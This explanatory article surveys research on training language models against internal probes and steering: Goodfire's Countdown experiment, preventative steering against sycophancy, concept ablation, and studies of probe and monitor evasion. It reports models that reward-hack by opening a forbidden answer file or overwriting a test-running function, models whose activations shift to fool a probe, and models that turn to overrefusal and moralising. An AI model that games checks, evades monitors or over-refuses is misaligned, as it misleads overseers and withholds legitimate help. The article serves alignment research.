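Goodfire, a company that rents out tools for studying the inside of models, published a detailed example in November 2026. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion weights, on an arithmetic game called Countdown. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, but its instructions give only a range containing the target. The exact number is in a file that the instructions forbid it to open.

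Ordinary reinforcement learning rewarded only correct answers. The share of attempts in which the model opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates of the weights. Goodfire's method changes the reward as follows:

1. The model makes 32 attempts at a puzzle. A correct solution after n tries earns r = 0.8 + 0.2/n, and a failure earns nothing.
2. A probe for cheating scores the activations at one layer for every token. The highest score, M, stands for the whole attempt.
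3. Software compares M with the other attempts in the group: s = (M − mean) / standard deviation.
4. It subtracts a multiple of s from the reward: r′ = r − λs, where λ is at most 0.4.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to make attempts with a higher r′ more likely.

Suppose one attempt opens the file and succeeds on the first try, earning 1.0, with an s of 1.5. With λ at 0.4, its reward drops to 0.4. Another attempt leaves the file alone and succeeds on the second try, earning 0.9, with an s of −0.5. Its reward rises to 1.1, so training now favours the honest attempt. λ shrinks when the 32 rewards are nearly equal and reaches zero if they are identical. If every attempt opened the file and succeeded on the first try, there would be no penalty, so the method has to work before cheating becomes widespread.

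In these experiments, cheating nearly disappeared within about ten updates, and by the end the model solved 96–98% of puzzles without opening the file. The effect carried over to chess puzzles with a forbidden answer file, which were not part of the training. The original model opened that file in 30% of the chess puzzles, the model given ordinary training in 99%, and the models trained with the probe in at most 0.4%.

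However, Countdown is an easy test. The target was always the lowest number in the stated range, so a model could earn full reward without opening the file by learning this pattern, and Fel and colleagues would count that as honest. The model also cheated through a tool call, which a harness could have refused. Fel and colleagues compared the probe with a method that discarded every attempt that opened the file, and that method worked in only one of three training runs. But none of their baselines penalised opening the file, so the experiment doesn't show that the probe was necessary. The probe would be more useful for cheating that leaves no trace in the record.

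Booth reports in TIME (*Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*) that the models in Goodfire's tests were about 1/300th the size of frontier systems. Naomi Saphra of Boston University told TIME that practical use depends partly on whether the improvement justifies the human effort of finding and interpreting the internal patterns. In *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire had already used probe scores as rewards to reduce false statements, and it reported that the probe still worked as a monitor afterwards.

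### Steering while the model learns

Persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, are directions for character traits such as sycophancy. Like the honesty direction, they are built by subtracting one average from another. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) explains that preventative steering adds such a vector, v, during fine-tuning to keep the model from learning the trait. The version in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) adds αv at one layer for every token, with α between 1 and 5, and stops when the model is released.

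Adding the unwanted trait through steering during training can keep the weights from learning it. Suppose, as a simplification, that fitting the training answers requires a projection of 3 along the sycophancy direction and the model's projection is 1. Ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights to add the missing 2. If steering adds it instead, the training data puts no pressure on the weights to increase the projection, and it returns to 1 once the steering stops. Subtracting the vector during training would have the opposite effect, because the weights would have to make up a larger gap.

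Fel and colleagues tested preventative steering on OLMo 3 7B, an open model that becomes more sycophantic when it trains on pairs of better and worse answers. They measured how often it abandoned an answer after a user insisted that the answer was wrong. Fewer than 1% of the training pairs looked sycophantic to a model acting as judge, and removing 30,000 pairs that activated a sycophancy probe hardly helped. Preventative steering gave moderate results. The best method penalised the square of this quantity:

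⟨∇s, v⟩ × ⟨h, v⟩

Here, s is the model's preference for the better answer over the worse one. The first factor measures how much a small change along the sycophancy direction v would alter that preference, and the second is the activation's projection onto v. The training penalizes the model for basing its preference on sycophancy, but the model can still represent it. This kept sycophancy close to its level before the training while preserving the gains on general benchmarks. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion weights.

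Preventative steering may weaken a model's refusals, as steering at runtime often does. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) points out that the method's inventors never tested for this.

### Removing a direction during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, removes a concept's direction from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning. The model then has to fit the training data without that direction, but it may find another direction to use instead.

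Fel and colleagues worked out how this happens in a small linear model. The removed direction receives no further training signal, so what the weights encode there doesn't change. But if the concept helps with the task, a new encoding immediately starts to grow along the direction that the next layer already uses, and it grows faster the more useful the concept is.

One remedy is to find the concept again and remove its new direction. In a small simulated network, the result depended on how often the removed direction was updated. With updates every 20 steps or less often, the concept kept coming back in a form that a linear probe could detect. With updates at least every ten steps, a linear probe found almost nothing, but the network still used the concept and reached 80% accuracy on its task, close to the best possible 80.6%. A small neural network trained as a probe could recover the concept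 almost perfectly.

The concept had survived as something close to a product. Suppose that a concept x and an unrelated feature c are each +1 or −1 equally often, and that the model stores c and the product xc. The product is +1 half the time whatever x is, so x can't be inferred from either stored number alone, and no weighted sum of the two separates the values of x. But multiplying them recovers x, because c × xc = x, and later layers can do something similar. A linear probe's failure to find a concept therefore doesn't prove that the concept is gone.

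Circuit breakers (Zou et al., 2024) are an earlier method of changing activations through training. They redirect the activations associated with harmful answers and preserve the others, so a harmful answer tends to break down into disrupted text. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon et al., 2026) notes that Bailey and colleagues later found that attacks designed for the purpose can get around defences inside the model.

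### The risk of training against a probe

The main objection to all these methods is that training can change the model's internal signals without fixing its behavior. This applies most strongly to probe-based rewards. Suppose a model cheats in half its attempts, and the probe scores each of those 4 and each honest attempt 0. The average penalty is 0.5 × 4 = 2. Training can reduce it to 0.4 either by making cheating rarer (0.1 × 4) or by changing the activations so that cheating scores only 0.8 (0.5 × 0.8). In the second case, the model cheats as often as before and the probe has become a worse monitor. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, called training on such signals "the most forbidden technique" in 2025. The forum post *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* accepts the objection to straightforward uses of such training on language models but defends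 research on the subject.

Libon and colleagues produced this failure. They took models that complied with harmful requests and trained them with a penalty for high scores on a harmfulness probe, letting the training algorithm calculate how to change the activations to lower the score. With a fixed probe, the penalty fell to zero but the models still gave harmful answers. Harmful answers became much less common when the probe was refitted after every update. A similar method raised Qwen3-14B's honesty on MASK from 47% to between 63% and 75%, depending on the probe.

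Models trained with the refitted probes almost never refused harmful requests outright. When asked how to make a bomb, one gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". Others often produced disrupted text. A probe that penalises harmful answers doesn't specify what a good answer would be.

Fel and colleagues tested ways of protecting the probe. In Countdown, one version let training change the activations directly through the probe, while the others used the probe's score only as a reward. In the first version, the original probe's accuracy at recognising forbidden tool calls fell from 98% to 57%, where 50% is chance. In the others it stayed at 87–90%. One of the reward-only versions computed the score from the activations of a separate, frozen model that processed the same text. The model in training can lower that score only by changing what it writes, not by changing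 its own activations.

This reply also has limits, because a model can write text that scores well without being useful. Fel and colleagues trained two small models with a frozen copy that rewarded harmless answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, harmfulness fell from about 0.7 to 0.01, but the models also refused 14–20% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. With longer training, their answers turned into long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which still received low harmfulness scores.

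The other main reply is to refit the probe after training. A new linear probe recognised forbidden calls in Countdown with 97–98% accuracy in every version, and Libon and colleagues found that new probes detected harmfulness and dishonesty about as well as before training. These results suggest that refitting works for known behaviour. But the Countdown test used recordings of the original model's attempts, so it doesn't show that a probe would catch a new kind of cheating by the trained model. Refitting also requires labelled examples of the behaviour, which a developer won't have for cheating that nobody has noticed.

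### Why the experiments disagree

Using the probe's score only as a reward did not always stop the model from evading the probe. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems where it could cheat by overwriting the function that runs the tests. They ran each experiment ten times, and most runs with a simple probe penalty still ended in cheating. The model first learned to cheat in ways the probe had missed from the start. Its activations shifted in ways that lowered the probe's score only after cheating had become common.

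Several differences could explain why Goodfire got better results. One of its probes was trained on attempts at the same game, while the simple probe that Wong and colleagues used was trained on other data. Countdown also had an easy, honest way to earn full reward, whereas Qwen3-4B initially solved only about 20% of the programming problems. Wong and colleagues found that without any monitor, all runs on the hard problems ended in cheating, compared with 60% on an easier set.

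A probe's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of its usefulness. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that were wrong at random 10% or 30% of the time, and these did as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. Unlike random errors, a real monitor's errors follow a pattern that a model can learn to exploit.

For probes, they recommend dropping flagged attempts from the training data instead of penalising them. This prevented the shift in activations, but the model still sometimes learned forms of cheating that the probe missed. Combining this with easier problems and a lower threshold reduced sycophancy in a medical chat task to the level of a model trained without a reward for sycophancy. The same changes did little to reduce invented facts in biographies, where the probe caught only about 30% of the cheating that emerged.

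A developer might keep a second monitor out of training and use it to check the result. Wong and colleagues provide some evidence on this approach, though their monitors were language models that judged the text, not probes. In three runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges kept out of training fell by 30–34%. A monitor kept out of training is therefore less independent than it seems if it shares weaknesses with the monitor used in training.

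Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, use a monitor to detect cheating during training. They confine what the model learns from a flagged attempt to a separate set of weights, which they remove after training, rather than penalising the attempt. This can also remove forms of cheating that the monitor missed, but they have tested it only on small models with simple monitors that read text.

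### What changes when the intervention is in the weights

A model trained in one of these ways needs no extra computation when it runs. This saves little compared with using probes, which add very little computation themselves. It matters more that these methods can help people who have no access to the model's internals. The shop that rents its model can't steer it or attach a probe, but it would benefit if the developer had used these methods in training.

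The change may also be harder for a hostile operator to remove. Libon and colleagues applied a standard tool for removing refusal directions to their models, and harmfulness scores rose by at most 0.07. In an ordinary safety-trained Llama model, the score rose from 0.09 to 0.76. But their models rarely refused even before the tool was applied, so it had little to remove. An attacker who targeted whatever keeps these models harmless might raise the scores more.

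The drawback is that the developer can no longer switch the intervention off. A developer can raise a runtime classifier's threshold the same day if it flags too many harmless requests, but if training has made a model refuse too much, the developer has to train it again or restore an earlier copy of the weights, which loses whatever the model has learned since. Further fine-tuning may hide the change without undoing it. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) examined five models with steering built into their weights and found that the edits persisted through later fine-tuning even when the steered behaviour had disappeared.
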